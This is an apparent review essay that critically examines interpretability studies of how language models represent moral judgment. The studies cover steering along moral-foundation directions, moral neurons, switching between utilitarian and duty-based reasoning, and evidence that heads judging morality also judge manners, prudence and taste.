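In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer where the line fitted well and k was positive. Pushing towards care raised the care score, and pushing away lowered it. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 1.42, so the largest push moved the score by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The slope for the base version of Mistral-7B is 0.13, so the largest push moved the score by less than 0.03 points.

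The pushes did little general damage. In the 11 models that Yu and colleagues checked on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points. If the pushes had worked by disrupting the model as a whole, accuracy would have fallen further.

The researchers also replaced the full direction with the combined vectors of the ten closest SAE features. This produced a steeper slope than the full direction in 17 of 20 combinations across four models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features moved the loyalty and authority scores, which the full direction had barely changed. A small set of features is therefore enough to shift the ratings. But the features did not isolate the moral content more cleanly in that model, because they also lowered its MMLU score by up to 3.45 points, compared with 0.6 for the full direction. The two results are also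 not independent, because the researchers chose the features for their resemblance to the direction.

The most important question for the view that moral content has parts of its own is whether steering a model towards care also changes its scores on the other foundations. Yu and colleagues did not test this in their appendix on steering, where they scored each direction only on its own part of the questionnaire. If steering raised the care score by 0.28 points and changed nothing else, the result would fit separate parts, while a rise of 0.28 in all five scores would fit a general moral tendency. The reported slope would be the same in both cases.

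One version of the second possibility is that steering simply makes the model choose higher numbers. The researchers corrected for this kind of response habit in the values questionnaire, but they describe no such correction for the moral questionnaire. They also did not report how steering affected judgments about manners. They used social-norm violations as a control when finding the directions and features, but not when measuring the effects of steering.

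Yu and colleagues did not steer with random vectors either, so the 68 straight lines are hard to interpret. Small changes to the input of any smooth function produce roughly proportional changes in its output, so a meaningless direction could also yield a straight line. Its slope would be positive in some layers and negative in others. They searched every layer, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, and kept the one with the steepest positive slope that passed their test of fit. Some random directions would pass the same test. It would be useful to compare the slopes for foundation directions with the best slopes for many random ones.

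### Theoretical fit or breadth

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues went beyond the moral questionnaire and asked the models about personal values and politics. They built a direction running from authority to care and steered the models along it as the models answered. Psychologists have found that people who stress binding foundations, such as authority, tend to be more conservative. A push towards care should therefore raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the models describe themselves as more liberal.

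Across six value scores and 14 models, 64 of 84 changes (76%) were in the predicted direction. This is weaker evidence than 84 independent tests would provide, because two of the six scores are broader groupings that include the other four. The correction for response habits also measures each value relative to the model's average rating, so when some values rise, others must fall.

Political self-description moved in the predicted direction in only four models. It hardly moved in four others, and in the remaining six the push towards care made it more conservative. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is noisy and that instruction training suppresses political self-description. The training could explain the four models that hardly moved, which are all instruct models. It does not explain the six that moved the wrong way well, since four of those are base models.

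If steering had also changed the political answers, a supporter of moral foundations theory would count this as a success, because the direction would have changed what the theory says it should. A sceptic would say that a direction that shifts personal values, political identity and moral ratings together is too broad to be a specifically moral part. Outcomes that the theory does not connect to care or authority would help distinguish these readings. If the direction is specific, values such as pleasure, ambition and excitement should not change. The questionnaire covers ten basic values, but the published results include only those with a predicted direction of change.

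### Moral neurons

In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits*, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) looked for moral parts among individual neurons, using 240 pairs of moral and immoral statements about the five foundations and liberty. For example, one pair contrasts the statement that people should always help a stranger in distress with the statement that ignoring a stranger's suffering is acceptable. The researchers found the most specialised neurons for care and sanctity, and fewer for fairness and loyalty. They concluded that ablating such neurons can change a model's ethical decisions.

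COAI's *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, a summary of preliminary results, sets a low threshold for classifying a neuron as moral. The neuron had to be more active for the moral statement in at least 55 to 60% of pairs, and the difference in activity had to reach a small minimum, typically 0.005. If each of the six concerns had 40 pairs, a neuron with no preference would still favor the moral statement in at least 22 of them (55%) about 32% of the time, and in at least 24 (60%) about 13% of the time. In a model with many thousands of neurons, chance would produce a long list of candidates, although the minimum difference would remove some.

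The ablation is therefore the more important test. The researchers had each model write responses with the selected neurons intact and with them set to zero, then scored both sets with a classifier they had trained to tell moral from neutral text. Without the care neurons, some models wrote less empathetic and more indifferent responses. Making the same neurons more active sometimes had the opposite effect.

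COAI's account gives no effect sizes and mentions no ablation of randomly chosen neurons. The neutral statements served as a control for the neurons' activity. The ablations sometimes changed neutral text and even grammar, and some sanctity neurons overlapped with patterns of punctuation. The classifier measures how moral a response sounds, so a colder tone could change the score even if the model still condemned the same acts.

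In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) measured verdicts more directly. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they computed the difference between what the neurons added at the last token of each sentence, then steered the model along that difference in ten layers. They measured how far the model's raw scores for permissive next words exceeded those for restrictive ones.

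In 95% of trials on neutral prompts about the weather, geography and mathematics, the push shifted the margin by less than 0.078, so a moral pair counted as a success only if its margin shifted by more than that in the expected direction. At the best strength, 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%) succeeded. The model already preferred a permissive word for 253 pairs before the push, which raised that number to 278.

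The neuron results look far stronger, but they count a pair as "flipped" when its margin shifts by more than a lower threshold of 0.039. A shift of that size multiplies the odds of a permissive word by about 1.04, enough to raise an even chance to 51%. By this measure, pushing five neurons in each of two late layers flipped all 284 pairs, and pushing the other way reversed every one. Pushing a single neuron per layer did so for 89%. These flips can't be reversed verdicts, since most pairs were permissive to begin with.

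Liga and Yu also tested each neuron first, and if pushing it up made the model less permissive, they pushed it down instead. This makes success likely for any neuron with some influence on the next word, even one unrelated to morality. They also selected neurons separately for each pair of sentences, based on how much their activity differed between the two, so the result does not identify a fixed set of moral neurons.

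Liga and Yu's test for side effects was much less sensitive than their test for moral effects. Steering changed none of the 852 control outputs, three for each pair. But a model that gives "Paris" a very high probability as the capital of France will still write "Paris" after a small push, while the margin measured for each moral sentence registers even a tiny shift. If only changed outputs had counted in the moral test, most of the moral sentences would probably have seemed unaffected too. None of the control prompts involved another kind of norm, and Liga and Yu left random directions to future work. Liga and colleagues later compared moral with other judgments and found attention heads that serve both.

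*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reports that neurons with ethics-related descriptions were over-represented among the most prominent ones on moral prompts, especially trolley problems. Neurons for the subject matter of the stories also remained prominent. The study looked only at which neurons were active and did not intervene on them, so they might be active on moral prompts without affecting the verdict.

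### What the foundations share

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Orion Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) is the most detailed study of how the foundations relate to each other. It examined three base models from the OLMo family, developed by the institute Ai2. For each of six foundations, including liberty, the dataset had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence matched for topic, length and structure. A simple classifier learned to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, and the direction it relied on became the direction for that foundation.

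Two directions of length one have a dot product of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between the six moral directions, the average in the smallest model was 0.26. For six non-moral properties, such as tense, topic and sentiment, the same procedure gave 0.013. So the moral directions are distinct, but unlike the others they share something. If every pair of directions overlapped equally, each could be written as

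r = √0.26 m + √0.74 e

where m is a component common to all six foundations and e is the part peculiar to one of them. By this measure, about a quarter of each direction is common to all the foundations and three quarters is its own. Reblitz-Richardson calls this integration, as opposed to collapse into one moral direction or complete isolation. The common part may not be specifically moral, since moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and the study did not include a set of emotional but non-moral sentences to check.

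This overlap makes it harder to intervene on one foundation alone. Adding α times the care direction also moves the hidden state about 0.26α along the fairness direction. The overlap in Yu and colleagues' experiment was probably larger, because they subtracted the same social-norm average from all five foundations. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral properties with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average dot product between their directions rose from 0.013 to 0.53. Steering Yu and colleagues' models towards care may therefore have raised several other scores.

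The arrangement of the directions did not follow moral foundations theory. Care paired most consistently with sanctity, although the theory classes care as an individualizing concern and sanctity as a binding one. The formal test for that divide could not have produced a significant result, since six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, making 0.10 the smallest possible p-value. But when Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group the moral sentences by their hidden states, without labels, the groups hardly corresponded to the foundations either.

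The directions also depended heavily on the sentences used to build them. Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of directions from 30 of the psychologists' original scenarios. The dot products between the two directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Within the first set, directions for different foundations had an average dot product of about 0.41 when computed the same way. The second set used only five scenarios per foundation, so much of the mismatch may be noise. Still, anyone who intervenes on "the authority direction" should check that the result holds for a direction built from other sentences.

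Dilemmas pose another problem for this view. If a model judged a conflict between care and authority by combining a care part with an authority part, its direction for such conflicts should lie mostly in the plane spanned by the care and authority directions. Only about 12% of the direction lay in that plane, compared with 4% for pairs of unrelated foundations. The rest may reflect the conflict itself, or only the more narrative style of the dilemmas.

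Even so, the paper contains the most direct evidence for separate parts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Reblitz-Richardson removed each foundation's direction in turn and measured how well the model continued text about all six foundations, a comparison missing from Yu and colleagues' steering experiment. The specificity score is the average effect on the foundation whose direction was removed, minus the average effect on the other five, so a negative score means the model got worse at continuing text about the matching foundation than about the others on average. The score was −0.12 at layer 4 and fell to −0.32 at layer 14. Adding the directions had the opposite effect, with scores from 0.08 for the weakest push to 3.59 for the strongest. The strongest push put the model in states far from its normal ones.

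Reblitz-Richardson calls these tests preliminary and uncontrolled because they included no random directions. The comparison does rule out some kinds of generic damage, however. Removing some directions may do more harm than removing others, and some foundations may be easier to disrupt, but these differences cancel out in the average score because each direction is matched once with its own foundation and once with each of the other five. The score could still be due to chance, because the ablations used only 48 prompts and the paper gives no margin of error. An average could also hide a strong effect for one or two foundations and none for the rest.

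Each direction came from sentences paired with others on the same topic, so subject matter alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, but vocabulary might. A direction that makes words such as "cruel" and "suffering" more likely would help a model continue a passage about cruelty. Removing it would make those continuations worse, even if the model didn't use it to decide that cruelty is wrong. The experiment measured continuations, not verdicts, so it cannot distinguish a direction the model uses to judge cruelty from one that helps it write about cruelty.

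## The case that utilitarian and duty-based reasoning can be switched separately

Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on everyone's welfare, while deontologists ask whether it respects duties and rights. Both may condemn the same lie, so finding components that respond to cruelty or cheating would not show which kind of reasoning a model uses. Some researchers think that models have partly separate mechanisms for the two frameworks, and that an intervention can favor one without harming general competence.

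Learning to predict text could favor separate routes for utilitarian and duty-based reasoning, just as it could favor components for particular moral concerns. One politician defends a war by counting the lives it will save, and another opposes it because some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, so their speeches continue differently. The two frameworks recommend different acts in many dilemmas, and in *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) take this conflict as a sign that models have internal points where the computation can follow either framework.

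### Different reasons for the same choice

In an early attempt, Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, steered Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with 18 layers. The method, SARA, needs three prompts: a dilemma, a sentence stating that only moral duties matter, and a sentence stating that only consequences matter. It records each neuron's activity across the tokens of each prompt and compresses the three records to the same length. It then measures how similar the neuron's pattern on the dilemma is to its pattern on each sentence, and rescales the neuron:

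new activity = activity × (1 + similarity to the attracting sentence − similarity to the repelling sentence)

Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.6 to the duty sentence and 0.4 to the consequence sentence. Steering towards duty multiplies its activity by 1.2, and steering towards consequences multiplies it by 0.8. SARA only strengthens or weakens existing activity, whereas ordinary steering can add activity where there was none.

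Tlaie tested the method on a dilemma about someone who discovers that a parent has committed a crime. In the published example, the model recommended reporting the parent with or without steering, but steering shifted its reasons towards duties or consequences, as intended. Two larger models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, classified the answers by school of ethics. With five answers per layer, steering towards a framework made reasons from that framework more common, most clearly in the early and late layers.

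The unchanged choice doesn't show whether SARA altered the model's reasoning or only the wording of its justification, because a utilitarian and a deontologist might both report the parent. A dilemma on which the two frameworks disagree would have been more informative.

### How to find and cut a branch

Yuan and colleagues looked for the components involved in each kind of reasoning in three small chat models, Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B. They began by training a linear predictor on each attention head's output for questions from ETHICS, a collection of moral test items. The deontology questions ask whether an act is acceptable, and the utilitarian ones ask which of two situations is more pleasant. They counted a head as relevant to a framework if the predictions correlated strongly enough with the right answers (above 0.40 in Llama), and many heads met the threshold for both frameworks.

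The researchers chose neurons by a different rule. A model has an output vector for every token, which it uses to compute how probable that token is. The researchers took the vectors for the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology" and computed the dot product of each with every neuron's input weights. In Llama, a neuron counted as utilitarian if its dot product with the "utilitarianism" vector was at least half a standard deviation above the average for its layer, and they used the same threshold for deontology.

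A layer is a branch point if it has at least one shared head and its two sets of neurons differ. Within a layer, the neurons read the hidden state after the heads have added their output to it. To suppress deontology, the researchers compute what each neuron would do without the shared heads, and impose that value only on neurons selected for deontology alone:

x' = x − (output of the shared heads)

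neurons selected only for deontology: respond to x'

all other neurons: respond to x

This intervention is narrower than deleting either the heads or the neurons, because the shared heads still influence every other neuron and the suppressed neurons still receive information from all the other heads.

However, the branch points are less distinctive than their name suggests. The researchers set the limit on overlap so high that only identical sets of neurons would fail, so every layer with a shared head qualified. In Llama, that was 25 of the 32 layers. The number of selected neurons also follows from the threshold, which was half a standard deviation above the mean. In a bell curve, 30.9% of values lie above that point, and in Llama the procedure selected 30.6% of neurons for utilitarianism and 30.3% for deontology. Two unrelated sets of that size would share about 9% of all neurons, and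 these share about 10%. The same rule would probably find equally divergent sets for two words that have nothing to do with morality, such as "violin" and "harvest".

The intervention must therefore show that the branches matter. Yuan and colleagues gave the models 495 summaries of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and asked for a verdict, followed by a one-sentence reason beginning "From a", with the name of a framework next. Their score is the probability of "utilitarianism" as a share of the combined probability of the two names:

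| Model | No intervention | Deontology suppressed | Utilitarianism suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Five of the six changes went in the intended direction, and most were large. In Vicuna, suppressing deontology had the opposite of the intended effect and made the model name utilitarianism less often, though Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response.

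### How to set the balance

The researchers then turned this switch into a dial. They ran each model on about 14,000 other Reddit conflicts, once with each framework suppressed, and recorded the hidden states at the branch points. From these they extracted a pair of directions with Common Spatial Patterns, a technique from the analysis of brain waves. For any direction w, it computes

ratio = (variance of h·w with deontology suppressed) / (variance of h·w with utilitarianism suppressed)

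The direction with the highest ratio becomes the utilitarian direction u, and the one with the lowest becomes the deontological direction d. This method searches for directions along which one set of runs varies much more than the other. Unlike a difference in means, it doesn't use the average gap between the two sets.

The user chooses a utilitarian share α, such as 0.8. The procedure, Dual Logit Calibration, changes the hidden state just enough that its extents along u and d, converted into probabilities, match that share. With a = d − u and a scaling constant k, the smallest such change is

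h' = h + [ln((1 − α)/α)/k − a·h] a / |a|²

With α = 0.8, k = 1 and |a|² = 2, the target for a·h' is ln(0.25), or about −1.39. Calibration adds −0.94a to a hidden state with a·h = 0.5 and −0.19a to one with a·h = −1, so both end at −1.39. Ordinary steering would preserve the difference between them, but calibration erases whatever the scenario had contributed along a.

The formula does not guarantee that 80% inside the model becomes 80% in its answers, but Llama came close. Across 11 targets from 0 to 100%, its average error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for Vicuna and 8.6 for Yi. Vicuna also needed the branch-cutting step first, because calibration alone could not separate targets above 50% from those below.

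Yuan and colleagues compared the method with three others: stating the desired weights in the prompt, steering the most predictive heads, and steering a single layer with directions from prompts that named a framework. These alternatives had average errors of 10 to 15 points in Llama and 16 to 17 in Vicuna. Stating the weights in the prompt worked almost perfectly at 0 and 100% but poorly in between. None of these comparisons involved cutting branches selected for unrelated words, which would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

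The models mostly kept their general abilities. The researchers tested them on school mathematics, trivia and translation between French and English, and found noticeable losses only in Vicuna and Yi when the utilitarian share approached zero. Widespread damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the results.

### A framework's name and its reasoning

The main weakness is that Yuan and colleagues selected neurons by how well they matched the names of the frameworks, then scored the interventions by the probability of those same names. An intervention that changed only which words the model favors could therefore produce every result in the table. Each answer also gave a verdict before the reason, but the published results do not include how the verdicts changed. Yuan and colleagues explain that they use "decision point" to mean the choice of a perspective, not a verdict of right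 or wrong.

To check whether the reasoning matched the framework named at the start, people read 100 justifications from each of two models and judged that 81% of Llama's and 85% of Vicuna's did. But a model that has just written "From a utilitarian perspective" will usually go on to discuss consequences, even if the intervention changed only the name.

A supplementary test gives the view better support. Llama had to choose, by answering only A or B, whether respecting individual rights or maximizing welfare should generally take priority. With targets of 80, 50 and 20%, it chose welfare in 88, 47 and 13% of answers, respectively. Neither the options nor the answers contained the names of the frameworks, so the intervention affects more than those two words. It may still affect only which principle the model endorses in the abstract. The prompt also always listed rights as A and welfare as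 B, so a shift towards one letter would produce the same pattern.

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues) found that a direction contrasting utilitarian and duty-based reasoning shifted Mistral-7B's answers on a moral reasoning test as predicted (p = 0.011), but had no detectable effect on Gemma-2-9B's answers to the same test.

The Mistral result was also fairly specific. The ethical direction did not change answers to either of two political questionnaires. Directions for emotions did change Mistral's views on concrete policies, with positive emotions moving them left and negative emotions moving them right. If the ethical direction had only changed the emotional tone, it should have shifted the political answers too.

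### Pushes towards virtue and towards breaking rules

An intervention could also change verdicts without favoring a framework. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B from vice to virtue within each of the five moral foundations. They used pairs of English and Chinese sentences that share a neutral opening but end in virtue or vice, such as helping or ignoring the animals at a shelter. For each foundation, the moral vector was the difference between the mean layer 17 activations for the virtuous and vicious sentences.

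GPT-5, used as the judge, rated more than 85% of the model's continuations as virtuous under strong positive steering and fewer than 20% under equally strong negative steering. In one example, steering turned a remark about an injured bird into a story in which a girl picks up the bird to help it. A utilitarian and a deontologist would both approve of what she does, so a large change in moral tone need not involve a change of moral framework.

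The vectors' effects overlapped too. Hu and colleagues ran a classifier on the steered hidden states and found that the fairness and loyalty vectors also strengthened the signal for respect for authority. All five vectors weakened the signal for degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured choices between acts using Contextual MoralChoice, a dataset of 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Variations state the good consequences of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with the chooser's family. Across 22 models, most variations made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option.

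Sauter and Schirmer built a steering vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each kind of variation (consequences, emotion and relationships), using the difference in means between the variations and the original dilemmas. They gave more weight to dilemmas where the variation had made rule-breaking more likely. On 32 new dilemmas, each unit of steering strength raised the probability of the rule-breaking option by 2.2 percentage points for consequences, 2.6 for emotion and 1.7 for relationships, or roughly 11, 13 and 9 points at the maximum strength of 5. Negative steering had the opposite effect. Scores on general benchmarks fell by 1 to 3 points.

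Each unit of the consequence vector had an effect of 2.5 points on the original dilemmas, slightly more than the 2.2 points on the versions with added consequences. If the vector made the model more responsive to stated benefits, its effect should have been larger when the dilemma stated them. Sauter and Schirmer interpret the result as the vector simulating the missing context. The same numbers would result if the vector simply made the model more willing to break rules, which would also explain why the vectors for emotion and family ties pushed choices the same way.

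### Two processes, two vocabularies or more approval

As with the vmPFC patients, more concern for welfare and less aversion to harm can produce the same answers. For a model, a change of vocabulary is a further possibility. Three kinds of case can tell the explanations apart, provided that researchers record the verdict after steering the model towards consequences:

| Act | Verdict if the model weighs consequences more | If only its vocabulary changes | If it approves of harm more readily |
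|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm | more approval | no change | more approval |
| Breaking a rule with no benefit to anyone | still disapproval | no change | more approval |
| Following a rule that leads to a greater harm | less approval | no change | more approval |

Most experiments include only dilemmas like those in the top row, where weighing consequences and tolerating harm have the same effect. Dilemmas in which a rule leads to greater harm are the most useful, because the two explanations predict opposite changes there.

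*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. It varies a question's framing (whether it mentions a social rule or the effects on those involved) independently of the right answer ("acceptable" or "unacceptable"). In Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction tracked the framing and another tracked the answer. In Qwen, the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with framing and only 0.03 with the answer. These models therefore represent the difference between rules and consequences separately from the difference between approval and disapproval.

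Evidence that a model represents the two kinds of reasoning separately does not show that steering can change one without the other, and Shi's steering results conflict. In the main results, steering Qwen towards consequences at layer 10 raised its score for "acceptable" on rule-framed questions by 2.0 or 2.9, depending on the right answer, which fits a general push towards approval. In the layer-by-layer results, steering at the same layer and strength lowered those scores by 1.1 and 0.1 but raised the scores on consequence-framed questions, which fits a change specific to framing.

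Ten scenarios in which the frameworks disagree offer a better test. In one, a doctor has a single dose of medicine, and a 70-year-old was on the waiting list before a child. Giving it to the older patient follows the rule of first come, first served but saves about 60 fewer years of life. A push towards consequences should make the model less willing to approve of this choice. Instead, with the push, the model gave the answer that the rule supports in seven of the ten scenarios, up from four. On the consequence-framed questions, the push also raised the score for "acceptable" by 2.6 on average, but it didn't change any of the ten answers.

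Shi argues that a general push towards approval would have changed answers under both framings. But Shi also raises the possibility that the model was already confident about the consequence-framed questions, in which case a general push would not have changed those answers. A general push would also explain why a step towards consequences improved answers about rules. Ten scenarios are too few to be sure, but the results fit a change in approval better than a switch to consequentialist reasoning.

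Vocabulary is still a plausible alternative explanation for the framing direction. On newly written questions, a classifier trained on Qwen's hidden states identified the framing 59% of the time, while a simple keyword search did so 75% of the time. When a question had no framing, the model's position along the direction did not predict whether it would reason from rules or consequences (r = −0.06). Removing the direction had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments.

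The written reasoning of language models also fits poorly with the idea that a model chooses between two routes at the start of an answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An traced the reasoning of six models on three benchmarks and found that the ethical framework changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time. If separate routes exist, models switch between them within a single answer, and the framework named in a one-sentence justification reveals little about which route produced the verdict.

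## The case that one general system judges every kind of good and bad

English speakers use the same few words to criticize very different things, calling both thefts and answers to sums "wrong", and both people and paintings "bad". Cho and colleagues suspect that this habit shapes what language models learn, because words like "good" appear in similar contexts whatever they describe. A model could then predict text efficiently by computing a single measure of how well something meets a standard, and using it for every kind of standard.

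A model that used one general system to judge every kind of good and bad would still have to represent which standard applies in each case, since cutting a hedge badly is poor gardening but not morally wrong. However, it would have no components that judge only moral matters.

### A moral domain or a general capacity

Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment. In the 1970s, Elliot Turiel began to test whether young children distinguish moral rules from social conventions. He and his colleagues told children about simple misdeeds, such as hitting another child or wearing pajamas to school. If a child called an act wrong, the researchers asked whether it would still be wrong if the principal allowed it, or if it happened in another school or country.

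Most children could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention by their fourth birthday, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They judged hitting to be wrong everywhere, whatever the principal said, and explained that it harmed the victim. They thought breaking a convention was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Turiel concluded that morality is a separate domain, concerned with harm, justice and rights.

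Richard Shweder and his colleagues doubted that this domain has the same boundaries everywhere. They interviewed orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, who considered it a serious moral offence for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that these people believed the meal would deprive the father's soul of salvation, so they too were condemning a harm. Jonathan Haidt then asked people in the United States and Brazil about acts he had designed to be harmless, such as a family eating its own dog after a car had killed it. Many still treated the acts as moral violations, especially people of lower socio-economic status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether Turiel's test identifies a real psychological kind.

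In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012) define a norm as a rule about what is required, permissible or forbidden that holds independently of any law or institution. On their account, people have innate mechanisms that learn the norms of their community, store them in a "norm database", and motivate people to comply and to punish violators. The database can hold norms about worship, dress and the disposal of the dead as well as violence.

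This motivation does not depend on personal gain. Sripada and Stich cite an experiment in which players could pay to punish others who had contributed too little to a common fund. The players were anonymous and the groups changed after every round, so punishing brought no personal benefit, yet 84.3% of the players punished at least once.

Liga and colleagues cite this theory, along with Haidt's view that moral judgment rests on quick intuitions, as examples of the idea that moral judgment is one use of a broader capacity. They take no side on how people judge, but they test whether the idea holds for language models. Their test covers more than Sripada and Stich's theory because it includes prudence. People who check their tent before a camping trip act out of self-interest, whereas the norms Sripada and Stich describe motivate people to comply for the sake of complying.

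Turiel's theory is also hard to test by ablation. It predicts how judgments respond to a change of authority or place, and a model could show the two patterns he found, one for theft and one for bad manners, even if it used the same attention heads to judge both.

### 227 pairs of phrases

Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other by a single standard. Five people rated 242 of the pairs without knowing which standard each was meant to test. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which at least four of the five agreed about which phrase was better and by what kind of standard.

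| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Manners | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
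| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The 107 pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence are normative but not moral. The raters scored how far the difference within each pair was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. These pairs averaged 0.2, compared with 2.8 for the moral pairs. Every phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is" alone, because a component might respond to the word "morally" rather than to the act.

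The 14 models were the base and instruct versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each outcome before running any model on the new pairs.

### Ten heads in every model

To find candidate heads, Liga and colleagues used a separate set of 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones. They patched one attention head at a time from the better version in each pair into the worse one. In each model, they selected the ten heads whose effects on moral pairs most exceeded their effects on descriptive pairs.

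The size of an effect depends on the pair as well as on the head, so the researchers converted each effect into a share:

share of a head = |effect of that head| / (sum of |effect| over all heads)

Suppose a model had only three heads, with effects of 0.06, −0.03 and 0.01 on some pair. The absolute effects add up to 0.10, so the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If all three effects were twice as large on another pair, the shares would be the same. Shares therefore measure the size of each head's effect relative to the others, even when one kind of pair produces larger effects in every head.

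The main measure compares the combined share of the ten heads on the two kinds of pair:

ratio = (average share on moral pairs) / (average share on other normative pairs)

Heads specialised for moral judgment would have a ratio well above 1. The researchers decided in advance to count a 97.5% confidence interval entirely above 1.5 as a strong moral preference, and one entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful specialisation. They also mean-ablated the ten heads together and measured how much of the model's preference for the better version disappeared.

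| Measure | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of shares, moral to other normative | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) |
| Moral preference lost after ablation | 23% | 18% |
| Other normative preference lost after ablation | 28% | 21% |

The ratios are averages over the 14 models, and the losses are medians. Both intervals fall within the range that counts as no meaningful specialisation. Without the word "morally", the heads accounted for a slightly smaller share of the effect on moral pairs than on the other pairs.

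Shares ignore the sign of an effect, so a head that helped moral verdicts and hindered verdicts on manners could have equal shares on both. The ablation shows the direction of the ten heads' combined effect. Removing them weakened both kinds of preference, and the moral preference fell no further than the other. Removing ten random heads weakened the preferences by only about 1%.

The results for individual models are less certain than the average. With "morally", the ratios ranged from 0.83 to 1.22, and only eight models had intervals entirely between 0.8 and 1.25. The other models' intervals extended past one end of that range, but none lay entirely above it.

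The original search selected heads by comparing moral pairs with descriptive ones, which would favor heads for evaluation in general and could have missed specifically moral ones. Liga and colleagues therefore repeated the selection on a random half of the new moral pairs and tested the chosen heads on the other half. The ratio was still 1.04 with "morally" and 0.99 without it. They also searched directly for heads with a larger share on moral than on other normative pairs. The heads they found were no more selective than heads that distinguish two kinds of non-moral norm from the other two.

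The heads also do not depend on the word "morally" or on the researchers' own sentences. When "socially" replaced "morally", ablation removed 37% of the moral preference and 35% of the other normative preference. When the prompt was just the phrase followed by "is", with no example sentences, ablation removed 24% and 22%.

A further test used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, which Yuan and colleagues also used. Half describe acceptable acts, such as teaching a large dog to shake hands, and half describe unacceptable ones, such as smothering a crying baby. Every model rated the acceptable scenarios higher on the whole. Ablating the ten heads removed 37 to 39% of this difference, depending on the prompt, while ablating random heads removed 1 to 3%. This confirms that the ten heads matter for moral verdicts, but it can't show whether they also matter for other kinds of judgment, because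 ETHICS has no matching scenarios about manners or prudence.

### How much the heads share

The ten heads account for only part of each verdict. Removing them left about three quarters of the moral preference intact on the researchers' own pairs, so some of the remainder could depend on components that matter only for morality. The direct search for more selective heads makes such heads unlikely, but neurons and directions need to be tested separately.

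A head is also a large unit, and its output can contain several kinds of information at once. Liga and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of the ten heads, and it identified which of the five standards a pair involved 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier trained on the output of ten random heads was equally accurate. The heads' output therefore contains information about the standard as well as about good and bad, and the researchers do not know exactly what each head computes. A single head might process moral and prudential considerations differently.

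Some sharing is also inevitable because the models gave every verdict in the same words, such as "right" and "wrong". Whatever makes those words more likely will contribute to all the verdicts. When the task was to choose between two labelled options instead, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

But other measurements suggest that moral and other normative judgments share processing before the final choice of word. The ten heads divided their attention among the words of the prompt in almost the same way for both kinds of pair. In most models, the preference also reached the last token at the same layer for both kinds, or one layer apart. Adding "morally" to the prompt moved that point from about halfway through the model to about two thirds of the way through, whatever the phrase was about.

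### Good and bad without a norm

The heads' share of the effect was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on descriptive ones. At first this seemed to show that the heads were specialised for judging conduct, but the two sets also differed in subject matter. All 40 descriptive pairs were about things, such as a harvest or the taste of strawberries, while the normative pairs were about people doing something.

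To distinguish between the two explanations, Liga and colleagues wrote additional descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is being judged, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. They used three language models to check the pairs and kept 58. Without "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on the normative ones. With "morally", their share was about halfway between their share on pairs about things and their share on normative pairs.

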